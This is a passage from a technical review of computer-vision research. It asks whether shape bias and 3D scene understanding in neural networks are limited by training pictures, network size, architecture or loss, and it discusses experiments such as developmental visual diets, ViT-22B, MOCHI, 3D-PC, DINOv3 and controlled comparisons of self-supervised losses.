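This is good evidence that the training pictures matter more than the loss for shape bias, but weaker evidence about what networks represent. To compare the tasks, the team froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on ImageNet labels with cross-entropy, whatever loss had trained the earlier layers. Those final layers can discard shape. A frozen probe on ResNet-50's last convolutional block correctly identified the shape in 66.2% of images whose shape and texture conflicted, compared with 6.25% for guessing, even though the network itself mostly classified those images by texture.

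Altering pictures also comes close to altering the task. For example, distorting a photograph's colours while keeping its label trains the network not to let colour affect its answer. In SimCLR, the alterations largely define the task.

### Pictures that sharpen with age

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and degraded training photographs to match. The network is trained first on images resembling what a young infant might see, and the image quality gradually improves as training continues.

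For colour, the picture at age t is a mixture of a grey version and the original:

I_t = (1 − S_t) · I_grey + S_t · I_colour

where S_t rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. Blur shrinks with age in a similar way. For contrast, the program splits the picture into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark and deletes those too faint for a viewer of that age.

On ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder version reached 70% shape bias and improved accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. Earlier work had mostly credited blur, but in a version that reached 85% shape bias with all three changes, contrast alone gave 73% and blur alone gave 41%. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong, coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while faint ones carry texture.

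The order of the pictures mattered too. When the team used the same degradations in random order, the network chose shape less often, especially in the middle and later parts of training. The range of pictures and the loss were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the difference. Gradient starvation may have favoured shape here. If a network learns coarse structure before it sees much texture, little gradient may be left for learning texture later.

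The method also raised shape bias in eight other architectures and under two self-supervised objectives, SimCLR and BYOL, which train a network to match altered copies of the same picture. So the effect doesn't depend on labels. It may not extend to other kinds of self-supervised tasks, and most of the shape-bias figures come from one training run per model.

### Whether texture bias is the right diagnosis

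*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original finding. It points out that the "texture" in a conflicting image often includes colour and pieces of shape, and fills the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. The human observers also answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

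Their own test avoids conflicting cues, because a network might follow texture when it conflicts with another cue and still be able to classify images without it. Instead, the team weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

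| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The comparison between 27.6% and 79.5% is less convincing than it looks, because the shuffle was the stronger alteration. By the team's measurements, typical smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that no filter completely removes one cue without affecting the others, and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

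Comparing people and networks on the same alteration is safer, and the gap for local shape is large. Modern training nearly halved the loss of accuracy in the same architecture, which again suggests that ResNet-50's design is not the cause. But modern training changed regularisation and training time as well as the pictures. In the same study, ResNet-50s trained from scratch on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour, as expected if networks adapt to whatever predicts the label.

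Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both tests in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They argue that Burgert's team did not fully account for low-level texture. They also show that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture right 2% of the time scores the same as one that gets them right 80% and 20% of the time.

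In Hermann's experiment, training ResNet-50 on the rotation task instead of on labels raised its shape bias by about ten percentage points, mostly because the network became worse at classifying images by texture. The share of images it classified by texture fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while the share it classified by shape rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tried to measure shape recognition on its own in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognises both. With nine categories, guessing succeeds once in 81 tries. Training on stylised pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Lu and colleagues found a similar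 weakness using scenes whose contents together form the outline of an object. A network trained on style-transferred pictures recognised the hidden shape 14.3% of the time, compared with 36.2% for one trained on their infant-like pictures and 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Changing the pictures can therefore make a network use outlines more, but how much depends heavily on the test. Some other models do much better on the anagrams. SigLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, scored 77.8%, while a label-trained network with similar ImageNet accuracy scored 23.6%. The two differed in both training pictures and training task, so Doshi and colleagues' comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap. The same problem affects the survey of vision-language models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), where shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74% when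 the models answered questions about images.

### Snapshots and moving scenes

A more radical argument is that the main defect of photographs is their lack of motion, which cropping and blurring cannot fix. When someone walks past a wineglass on a table, its reflections shift and it covers different parts of the tablecloth, but its shape stays the same. That shape explains how the view changes, so a learner that has to predict the next view has a reason to learn it. In a labeled photograph, the outline is only one of several cues to the label, and often not the easiest to use.

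If this is right, networks that learn from video should rely more on shape. Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) tested this indirectly in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*. They trained a ResNet-50 to match features from different moments of the same clip, up to 2.56 seconds apart, and then tested it on single images. It handled changes in an object's appearance during a video better than a network trained on photographs with a similar method, MoCLR. On the frames furthest in time from a clear view, it recognised 57.2% of objects, compared with 50.0% for MoCLR.

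On a test that requires a network to label every pixel of a scene, the two were almost equal, at 39.4 and 39.2. So video did not help with every task that a better grasp of scenes might be expected to improve. Parthasarathy and colleagues had also changed how the network pools its features. They had selected videos whose contents resembled ImageNet's because they found that standard video collections led to worse features, which suggests that the subjects of the pictures mattered as well as the motion.

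Training on the infant-like pictures produced a shape bias of 90% without any motion, so networks evidently do not need moving scenes to learn to rely on outlines. This counts against a strict version of the argument. The argument is stronger for depth, where geometry gives it some support.

### Two surfaces, one picture

Suppose a camera photographs two sheets of matte white paper from directly in front and far away. Each sheet is folded into parallel ridges, and each face of a ridge appears 10 cm wide. The ridges are 10 cm high on the first sheet, so its faces tilt by 45°, and 5 cm high on the second, so its faces tilt by 26.6°.

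The brightness of a matte surface is

B = a · s · cos θ

where a is the share of light that the surface reflects, s is the strength of the light, and θ is the angle between the light and the line perpendicular to the surface. Let a and s both equal 1. The light comes from one side of the ridges, at 26.6° from the camera's line of sight for the first sheet and 45° for the second.

| | Deep folds | Shallow folds |
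|---|---:|---:|
| Tilt of the faces | 45.0° | 26.6° |
| Angle of the light from the line of sight | 26.6° | 45.0° |
| θ for faces towards the light | 18.4° | 18.4° |
| θ for faces away from the light | 71.6° | 71.6° |
| Brightness of faces towards the light | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Brightness of faces away from the light | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The two photographs are identical. No network could tell from the photograph alone how deep the folds are, whatever its size or loss.

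This is a special case of a result that Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1997), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, proved for all matte surfaces. The name refers to shallow sculptures that appear to have full depth from the front. If a surface has depth f(x, y) at each point of the picture, then any surface of the form

f̄(x, y) = λ f(x, y) + μx + νy

with λ greater than 0 can produce the same picture under a suitably changed light, including the shadows. The number λ flattens or stretches the surface, while μ and ν tilt it. For most surfaces the paint has to change as well. Where the original surface has a slope of p, pure flattening requires the new reflectance

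ā = a √((λ²p² + 1) / (p² + 1))

If λ is one half, places that originally sloped at 45° must reflect only 79% as much light as before, while level places keep their old colour. (The folded sheets needed no repainting because all their faces are equally steep, so a single change in the strength of the light could make up for it.)

Other ambiguities are more drastic. *From Shading to Local Shape* (2013) gives four combinations of a small curved surface and a light that produce exactly the same image, including one in which a bump becomes a hollow. Han, Nishino and Zickler (2025) point out in *Generative Perception of Shape and Material from Differential Motion* that any photograph could show a flat, suitably painted card, which they call the postcard explanation.

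Motion does not always solve the problem. Suppose a distant camera films a surface turning slowly about a vertical axis. The horizontal speed of each point in the picture is proportional to its depth times the speed of rotation, so a surface half as deep that turns twice as fast produces the same movement. Using a computer model of a head, Belhumeur and colleagues found that turning the normal head by 5° gave nearly the same picture as turning a flattened one by 7° or a stretched one by 3.5°. A larger movement, a closer camera or knowing how far the object turned can remove this ambiguity. The snapshot argument therefore requires either enough motion or a viewer who knows how the object moved.

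Small movements can still help in practice. Han and colleagues trained a network on about 100,000 three-frame clips of computer-generated objects, most of them turning by a few degrees, with the true shapes and materials as targets. The network produced several explanations for an ambiguous still picture, including bumps, hollows and postcards. When the object moved, its answers quickly became more accurate and more alike. The theorem covers matte surfaces, but some of these objects were shiny, and the way highlights move across a shiny surface provides additional evidence.

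### What many photographs can settle

A model trained on a million photographs can learn which scenes are common, and use that to resolve an ambiguity that geometry leaves open in a single photograph. Suppose a photograph could show either deep folds lit at 26.6° or shallow folds lit at 45°. If deep and shallow folds are equally common, but light at 26.6° is nine times as common as light at 45°, the folds are nine times as likely to be deep as shallow.

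Researchers have supplied this knowledge by hand for faces. *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (2017) describes a 2001 method that resolved the bas-relief ambiguity by assuming that faces are symmetrical, that the forehead and chin are at about the same depth, and that a face's depth is about twice the distance between the eyes.

Learning such regularities from photographs alone is harder. If every head in the world were flattened to half its depth, and the lights and skin colours were adjusted to match, a collection of pictures taken from the front would look the same as before, however large it was. Pictures from the side would reveal the change, because a flattened head has a flattened profile. No person would have to appear twice, as long as the collection showed faces from many directions.

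*Unsupervised Generative 3D Shape Learning from Natural Images* (Szabó, Meishvili and Favaro, 2019) describes a training method based on this idea. One network generates a 3D face with its colours and a background. A fixed program then draws the face from a random viewpoint, and a second network is trained to distinguish the drawings from real photographs. A face that is too flat may look real from the front but will look wrong from the side, so the first network has to improve its shape. It learned to generate recognisable 3D faces from photographs without labels, depth measurements or a second view of anyone.

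The team also prove that the invented scenes will follow the same distribution as the real ones if certain conditions hold. The drawing program must be able to reproduce the photographs, and the distribution of viewpoints must be known and independent of the objects' shapes. The networks must also be large enough, and training must find the best solution. The most demanding condition is that only one distribution of 3D scenes could have produced the collection. If several could, Szabó and colleagues write, "there is no way for any learning algorithm to choose between them" without prior knowledge.

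*Photo-geometric autoencoding to learn 3D objects from unlabelled images* (Wu, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) used symmetry as that prior knowledge. Its network splits a photograph into a symmetrical front view, a 3D shape and a viewpoint, and is trained to rebuild the photograph from them. It recovered the shapes of human faces, cat faces and cars, again from single pictures.

These results weaken the claim that still photographs are the bottleneck for a scene model. The collections contained evidence about 3D shape, and a suitable training task extracted it. But the researchers also built in the rules for drawing a 3D shape as an image, along with an assumption of symmetry or a known range of viewpoints, and each collection showed only one kind of object. Faces are similar enough that one person's profile is evidence about the shape of another's. The objects on a cluttered table have much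 less in common, and people mostly photograph tables from above, so some of the views that would expose a wrong shape may be rare in the collection. Training on several views of the same scene supplies some of the missing evidence directly.

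## The case that the network is the bottleneck

The methods that recovered 3D faces from single photographs had a built-in program for drawing a 3D shape from a chosen viewpoint, which ordinary classifiers lack. Some researchers think networks learn so little about scenes because they are missing this sort of structure, while others think most networks have been too small. Anyone with enough money can enlarge a network, but nobody is sure which structure to build in.

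The random-label result doesn't show whether networks are large enough, because a network can fit its training labels and still be too small to represent a scene. A larger network might also learn a better solution than a smaller one when both fit the labels.

### A classifier with 22 billion parameters

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-22B, by far the largest vision transformer at the time. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. ViT-22B had more than 800 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. They trained it with a form of cross-entropy loss on about four billion images, with labels from a list of 30,000 classes. After further training on ImageNet, its shape bias reached 87%, compared with 96% for people and 20–30% for most earlier networks.

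So a labelling loss doesn't inevitably lead to texture bias. ViT-22B's training even used random crops, which Hermann and colleagues had found to favour texture. But ViT-22B also saw about 3,000 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains, so we can't tell from its shape bias whether the parameters or the pictures made the difference. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* found no clear relation between the shape bias of vision-language models and the size of their language part.

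A depth test on ViT-22B better separates the effect of parameter count from the effect of training data. Dehghani's team froze three networks and trained readouts on them to predict distances in driving scenes, using laser measurements as targets. The table gives the average error as a share of the true distance.

| Network | Parameters | Linear readout | Larger readout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-L | 0.3 billion | 22.2% | 12.1% |
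| ViT-e | 3.9 billion | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 16.6% | 9.5% |

ViT-e and ViT-22B learned from the same images, so the gap between them is mostly due to size, though ViT-22B also has some changes to its layers that keep training stable. ViT-22B has 5.5 times as many parameters, and its error was 19% lower with the linear readout and 15% lower with the larger readout. Dehghani and colleagues attribute the gap between ViT-L and ViT-e to the amount of training data, but ViT-e is also about 13 times as large as ViT-L, so that comparison can't separate the effect of data from the effect of size.

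This is good evidence that added capacity can improve what a network learns about depth, even when the task is still labelling. It is weaker evidence for a scene model, because distance on a flat road is closely related to height in the frame, and the test kept this cue, which Zou and Marttinen removed from their rendered scenes.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives a more general reason to expect larger networks to help. It proposes that networks trained on different data and tasks, including some trained only on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

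If one representation is best for a training task, small networks may be unable to compute it, and each will learn its own approximation. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best representation, and therefore to each other's representations.

On its own, this only takes a network to the optimum for its task, and the optimum for labelling may not include the distance to a wineglass. Huh and colleagues therefore add that fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks should rule out the ones that ignore reality. They accept that a system built for a single purpose may keep its shortcuts. In one of their results, CLIP's features became less similar to those of language models after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, although the network stayed the same size, which suggests how much the task matters.

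They also suggest that larger networks have a stronger bias toward simple solutions, which should make the networks more similar to each other. This bias could equally work against learning a scene model, since a shortcut is often the simplest solution. Hermann's deeper networks relied on the easy feature more than the shallow ones did.

The mathematical part of the paper describes an idealised learner that sees two observations, a and b, and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. With enough data and capacity, its features f satisfy

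⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If they do so four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is 1.39. Now suppose that every state of the world produces exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two states share either. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and captions, so both kinds of learner arrive at the same similarities. Photographs break this condition, because a doll's-house table and a full-sized one can look identical. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover observations that lose information.

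For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues listed the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many items appeared in both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared items out of ten. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement.

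Several replies in 2026 questioned whether the trend is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. For measures that compare all the distances between pictures, the score expected by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of pictures. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores. The growth in overall similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours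 remained.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) tested whether vision and language models agree about which items are nearest neighbours. When the search covered 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap between DINOv2's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not finer structure.

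*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that the pattern of relations among items converges as capacity grows, both locally and across the whole collection, while exact distances converge much less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies disagree partly because some use stricter measures than others. They show that Gröger's correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, and that some of the drop in Koepke's test occurs because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection lie closer to the original item. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

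Even complete convergence would not settle the question about scenes, because large networks could all converge on a representation that leaves out depth. Networks can also be similar because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models, but only 0.612 between trained ones. For vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether similarities between models held across image datasets depended more on the training objective than on model size.

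### Which object is different?

A more direct test of the size view is to check whether larger networks do better on problems about 3D shape. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test, called MOCHI. Each trial has three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. The objects include chairs, animals and invented shapes. Matching patches of colour or outline often fails, because two views of one object may look less alike than views of two different objects.

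More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials on over 2,000 sets of pictures. To test the networks, the researchers subtracted one picture's features from another's and used a linear classifier, trained on other sets of the same kind, to tell whether the two pictures showed the same object. They rescaled all scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.78.

| Training method | Base size | Large | Largest tested |
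|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| MAE | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

The largest DINOv2 model has about 13 times as many parameters as the base model and scores 0.11 higher. If every further thirteenfold increase added the same amount, DINOv2 would need about three trillion parameters to match people. Three models are too few to establish such a trend, and the smaller ones were trained partly to reproduce the largest one's outputs, so networks trained separately might gain more from size. Still, the gain from size is small compared with the gap between DINOv2 and people.

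MAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels, stayed at chance on a test of 3D shape at every model size. This counts against the view that network size is the bottleneck, because adding parameters did not help when the training task and pictures were fixed. But the test took MAE's features from a summary token that the reconstruction loss does not score directly, and Bonnen and colleagues think a different readout might suit MAE better.

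Part of the human advantage may come from having more time to look. People who see such pictures for less than a tenth of a second do only about as well as vision models. With more time, they move their eyes between informative parts of the objects, and they take longest on the trials where the models do worst. The tested networks do the same amount of processing for every picture. If time does explain part of the gap, this is a limit of their design that extra parameters might not remove. However, VGGT, a network trained to predict 3D structure from several views, has since matched people on MOCHI, so a suitable training task may be enough.

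### What the green camera can see

A second 3D test comes from *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which uses pictures of real scenes rebuilt in 3D from videos. The researchers added a green camera and a red ball to each scene and asked two questions about the same pictures: which of the two objects is nearer to the viewer, and whether the green camera has a clear view of the ball. The second question requires an observer to consider the scene from another viewpoint.

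People scored higher on the question about the camera's view (86.8%) than on depth order (74.7%), while networks did better on depth order. The researchers trained linear probes on the frozen features of more than 300 networks. On depth order, 15 networks fell within the human range and three did better than people. On the camera's view, the best network scored 53.8%, where guessing would give about 50%. Three commercial vision-language models, all long since superseded, scored between 50% and 52%.

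Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on depth order, with a correlation of 0.66. Linsley and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy as a stand-in for scale, but it also depends on the training data and methods, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of size. It suggests that networks learn useful depth cues along with object recognition. The researchers could not rule out that the cue may be as simple as the relative size of the ball and the camera.

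Next they fine-tuned the networks on 7,480 labelled pictures from 20 scenes. Almost all of them then beat people at depth order, and four reached human accuracy on the camera's view. To find out how, the researchers made new pictures in which the camera and ball moved step by step past an obstacle while the viewpoint stayed the same. People scored 87% on these, though only three took part, and the best network scored 66%. Maps of the picture regions that influenced the answers showed that fine-tuned networks located both the camera and the ball. The networks had apparently learned to judge from the size and position of the objects, without checking whether anything blocked the line between them.

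Linsley and colleagues blame both the networks' designs and how people train them, but their experiment can't show which matters more. Fine-tuning with yes-or-no labels on 20 scenes could easily teach a network a shortcut, so the same failure could also be expected if the loss or the pictures were to blame. The case for blaming the design would be stronger if a network with a built-in way of tracing lines through a scene passed the final test after the same fine-tuning.

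### When longer training damages the features

In the cases so far, extra capacity helped a little or did nothing. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 with 6.7 billion parameters and 1.7 billion training images, scale made some features worse until the developers changed the loss. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) reports that accuracy on ImageNet kept rising throughout a long training run, but the features of individual patches, which a readout needs to estimate depth or outline objects, got worse after about 200,000 steps. In the largest network, the score for outlining objects eventually fell below its early level. The problem appears in networks with more than about 300 million parameters.

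The original loss combined a term for the whole picture with a term for its patches. As training continued, the whole-picture term came to dominate. Each patch's features became more like the summary of the entire picture, and the network began to produce similar features for patches with little in common.

Siméoni and colleagues repaired this with a term that they call Gram anchoring. They keep a copy of the network from early in training, when its patch features were still good, and compare how the two networks relate the patches of a picture to each other. Let X_S hold the current features of all the patches, one patch per row and each row scaled to length 1, and let X_G hold the features from the early copy. The added loss is

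L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each entry of X Xᵀ is the similarity between two patches, and the loss adds up the squared differences between the early network's similarities and the current network's. If the similarity between the stem of a wineglass and the wall behind it was 0.1 in the early network and is now 0.6, that entry adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss. The features can change without adding to the loss as long as these similarities stay the same.

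The researchers added the term after a million steps, and the patch features improved within the next 10,000. The table compares readouts with and without the term. Depth error is in metres, for indoor scenes.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Outlining objects | Depth error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original loss | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| With Gram anchoring | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| With Gram anchoring, early copy sees sharper pictures | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

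The network's design and number of parameters stayed the same, so in this case the loss was keeping a large network from using its capacity well. However, Gram anchoring preserves relations that the network had already learned and adds no new information about the scene. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a version that took its reference from a DINO network clearly improved the matching of patches between views in a base-sized network, but did not do so consistently in a larger one.

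Web-DINO, the seven-billion-parameter model from Fan's study of web images, is also evidence against size as the main bottleneck. Its depth error on the same indoor scenes was 0.466, compared with 0.372 for a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion parameters and 0.309 for the final DINOv3. Web-DINO's training images went through much less selection, so the data may explain part of the difference.

### Built-in objects and parts

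Even if making the network larger doesn't help, it may still lack the right structure. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, a well-known 2022 article by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, argues for rethinking current networks and disputes the claim that those trained on photographs are the best available models of human vision. Supporters of that claim often point out that the networks predict brain activity and behaviour for large sets of pictures. Bowers and colleagues reply that a network can predict these well for the wrong reasons. For example, texture and shape usually go together in photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of people who rely on shape. Controlled experiments, which change one property at a time, reveal many differences between networks and people.

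In *Human shape representations are not an emergent property of learning to classify objects*, Malhotra, Bowers and colleagues altered simple shapes in different ways and found that people were especially sensitive to changes in the relations between parts, while neural networks were about equally sensitive to every kind of change. They then trained networks on shapes that could be reliably classified only by the relations between their parts, but the networks still did not become more sensitive to relations in general.

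That last result counts against blaming only the pictures, because training on the new pictures rewarded exactly the right feature. But the task was still classification, so the result doesn't show whether the loss or the network's design was at fault. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), a reply to Bowers and colleagues, argues that the remedy lies in the data and the learning algorithms. Another reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), argues that a good model must account for controlled experiments as well as observational data.

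Developmental psychologists have a different reason to favour built-in structure. Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies start with a small set of systems for reasoning about the world, one of which represents objects as connected bodies that move along continuous paths. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-old babies a rod moving back and forth behind a block until the babies lost interest. When the block was removed, the babies looked longer at two short pieces of rod than at a complete one, which suggests they had assumed a single rod and found the pieces surprising.

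The babies showed no such preference when the rod had stayed still. So even if the knowledge is innate, babies that age seem to need motion to use it, which also fits the view that still photographs are the problem. It is also uncertain whether the knowledge is innate. Alan Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen only the two visible pieces. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues later reported that newborns do fill in the hidden part under a different kind of motion.

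Engineers have tried to build objects into networks directly. The best-known design is Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. The network has a small number of slots, each meant to hold one object, and the slots compete for the parts of a picture. If kᵢ describes patch i and qⱼ describes what slot j currently holds, then, leaving out a scaling factor, slot j receives a share

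aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ·qⱼ) / Σₗ exp(kᵢ·qₗ)

of that patch. The shares of each patch add up to 1, so when one slot takes more of the wineglass, the others get less. Each slot then updates its contents from the patches that it won, and the competition repeats a few times. Trained only to rebuild its input, the network learned to put separate objects into separate slots in simple computer-generated scenes.

It did much worse on real photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues) kept the slots but trained the network to reconstruct features that a DINO model had computed from the picture, instead of the pixels. The slots then began to match real objects. The built-in structure was useful, but on photographs it also needed a suitable training task. Even a slot that holds every visible patch of a wineglass may contain nothing about the glass's distance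 or its far side.

Swapping one standard design for another has generally changed little, as when Hermann and colleagues replaced convolution with attention. But such swaps are a weak test, because none of those designs had objects or the geometry of viewing built in. It would be stronger evidence against the structure view if an ordinary network passed controlled tests of parts, hidden surfaces and lines of sight after only its task or training pictures were changed. VGGT's result on MOCHI is a step in that direction for 3D shape. A natural next test would be to fine-tune such a network on the pictures of the green camera and red ball, then test it with the ball moved behind the obstacle.

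## Experiments that change the loss and hold the rest fixed

The easiest way to compare training losses is to test existing networks. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 published networks, using probes on the frozen networks to estimate the distance of every pixel in NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes. The table gives the results for five of them.

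| Network | Training task | Training pictures | Depth error (metres) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| DINOv2 | Matching views of one picture | 142 million, specially selected | 0.33 |
| DeiT III | Labels | ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet | 0.42 |
| MiDaS | Depth | A mix of depth collections | 0.53 |
| MAE | Pixel reconstruction | ImageNet | 0.66 |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 400 million, with captions | 0.95 |

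No two rows of the table differ only in the training task, so the table can't show whether labels teach a network more about depth than depth measurements do. MiDaS, the largest of the five networks, was trained on depth measurements and still did worse than a network trained on labels. DINOv2 may also have had an advantage on this test, because its developers used several test collections, including NYUv2 itself, to choose its training pictures.

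The effect of a network's design also depended on its training task. Among networks trained to match captions from one public collection, a vision transformer had a depth error of 0.94, compared with 0.53 for a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. Among networks trained on ImageNet-22k labels, the transformer did better, with an error of 0.42 against 0.51. So a comparison of losses on one design may give a different result on another.

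El Banani and colleagues write that they would ideally have trained one architecture on one dataset with one recipe and changed only the objective, but that this would have cost too much. Later studies also compare published networks that differ in more than the objective. In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, Shkolnikov (2026) used linear probes to read the joint angles of a hand and concluded that the training objective matters more than the architecture. Two label-trained networks of different designs scored an R² of 0.38 and 0.41, while five networks trained in other ways scored about 0.55. But the label-trained networks were trained only on ImageNet, and the others on far more images. When Shkolnikov tested a version of the better label-trained network that was also trained on ImageNet-22k, it scored 0.05 higher, which closes about a third of the gap with the other five.

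### Seven losses on the same videos

Englert and Dubbelman made their controlled comparison practical by keeping the training runs small. Each took 144 to 224 GPU-hours, compared with about 22,000 for the original DINOv2. They kept everything but the task, the loss and the amount of computation largely the same, though some losses needed small extra modules during training. The encoder was a base-sized vision transformer, and the pictures came from Kinetics-700, a collection of videos of human actions.

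The seven losses come from four methods, including the latent prediction and pixel reconstruction introduced earlier. DINOv2 training assigns one crop of a frame to a set of learned clusters, and the network predicts the assignment from another crop. The network also makes a similar prediction for hidden patches. Denoising adds random noise to a frame and trains the network to recover the clean version.

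Englert and Dubbelman ran DINOv2 on single frames and the other three methods on both single frames and clips. For clips, they added a module after the encoder that combines information across frames.

The DINOv2 loss for a pair of crops u and v is

L = −Σₖ qₖ(u) log pₖ(v)

where qₖ(u) is the share of crop u assigned to cluster k, and pₖ(v) is the share that the network predicts from crop v. This is cross-entropy. If q were 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, it would be the same formula as for labels. So any advantage of DINOv2 over label training would have to come from the targets and the cropping, since the formula is the same.

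The table shows six of the tests the team ran with frozen probes after training. Higher is better except for depth error. The two camera columns give the share of estimates within a fixed tolerance.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Outlining objects | Depth error | Camera rotation | Camera movement | Point tracking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2, frames | 62.2 | 54.7 | 0.97 | 45.2 | 11.1 | 66.0 |
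| Latent prediction, frames | 48.3 | 38.1 | 1.11 | 39.0 | 10.8 | 66.4 |
| Pixel reconstruction, frames | 42.7 | 28.5 | 1.20 | 86.2 | 25.1 | 70.3 |
| Denoising, frames | 25.0 | 10.6 | 1.26 | 84.7 | 25.1 | 67.9 |
| Latent prediction, clips | 39.8 | 21.4 | 1.23 | 83.8 | 24.5 | 64.9 |
| Pixel reconstruction, clips | 23.6 | 11.5 | 1.21 | 90.7 | 34.8 | 71.4 |
| Denoising, clips | 17.4 | 6.2 | 1.26 | 88.6 | 31.8 | 69.7 |

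The first four rows are the most relevant to static images. With the same encoder and the same source of single frames, changing the loss moved camera-rotation accuracy from 45.2 to 86.2. This is strong evidence that the loss can determine which spatial information a network keeps. DINOv2 did best on labels, outlines and depth, but pixel reconstruction did much better on camera motion.

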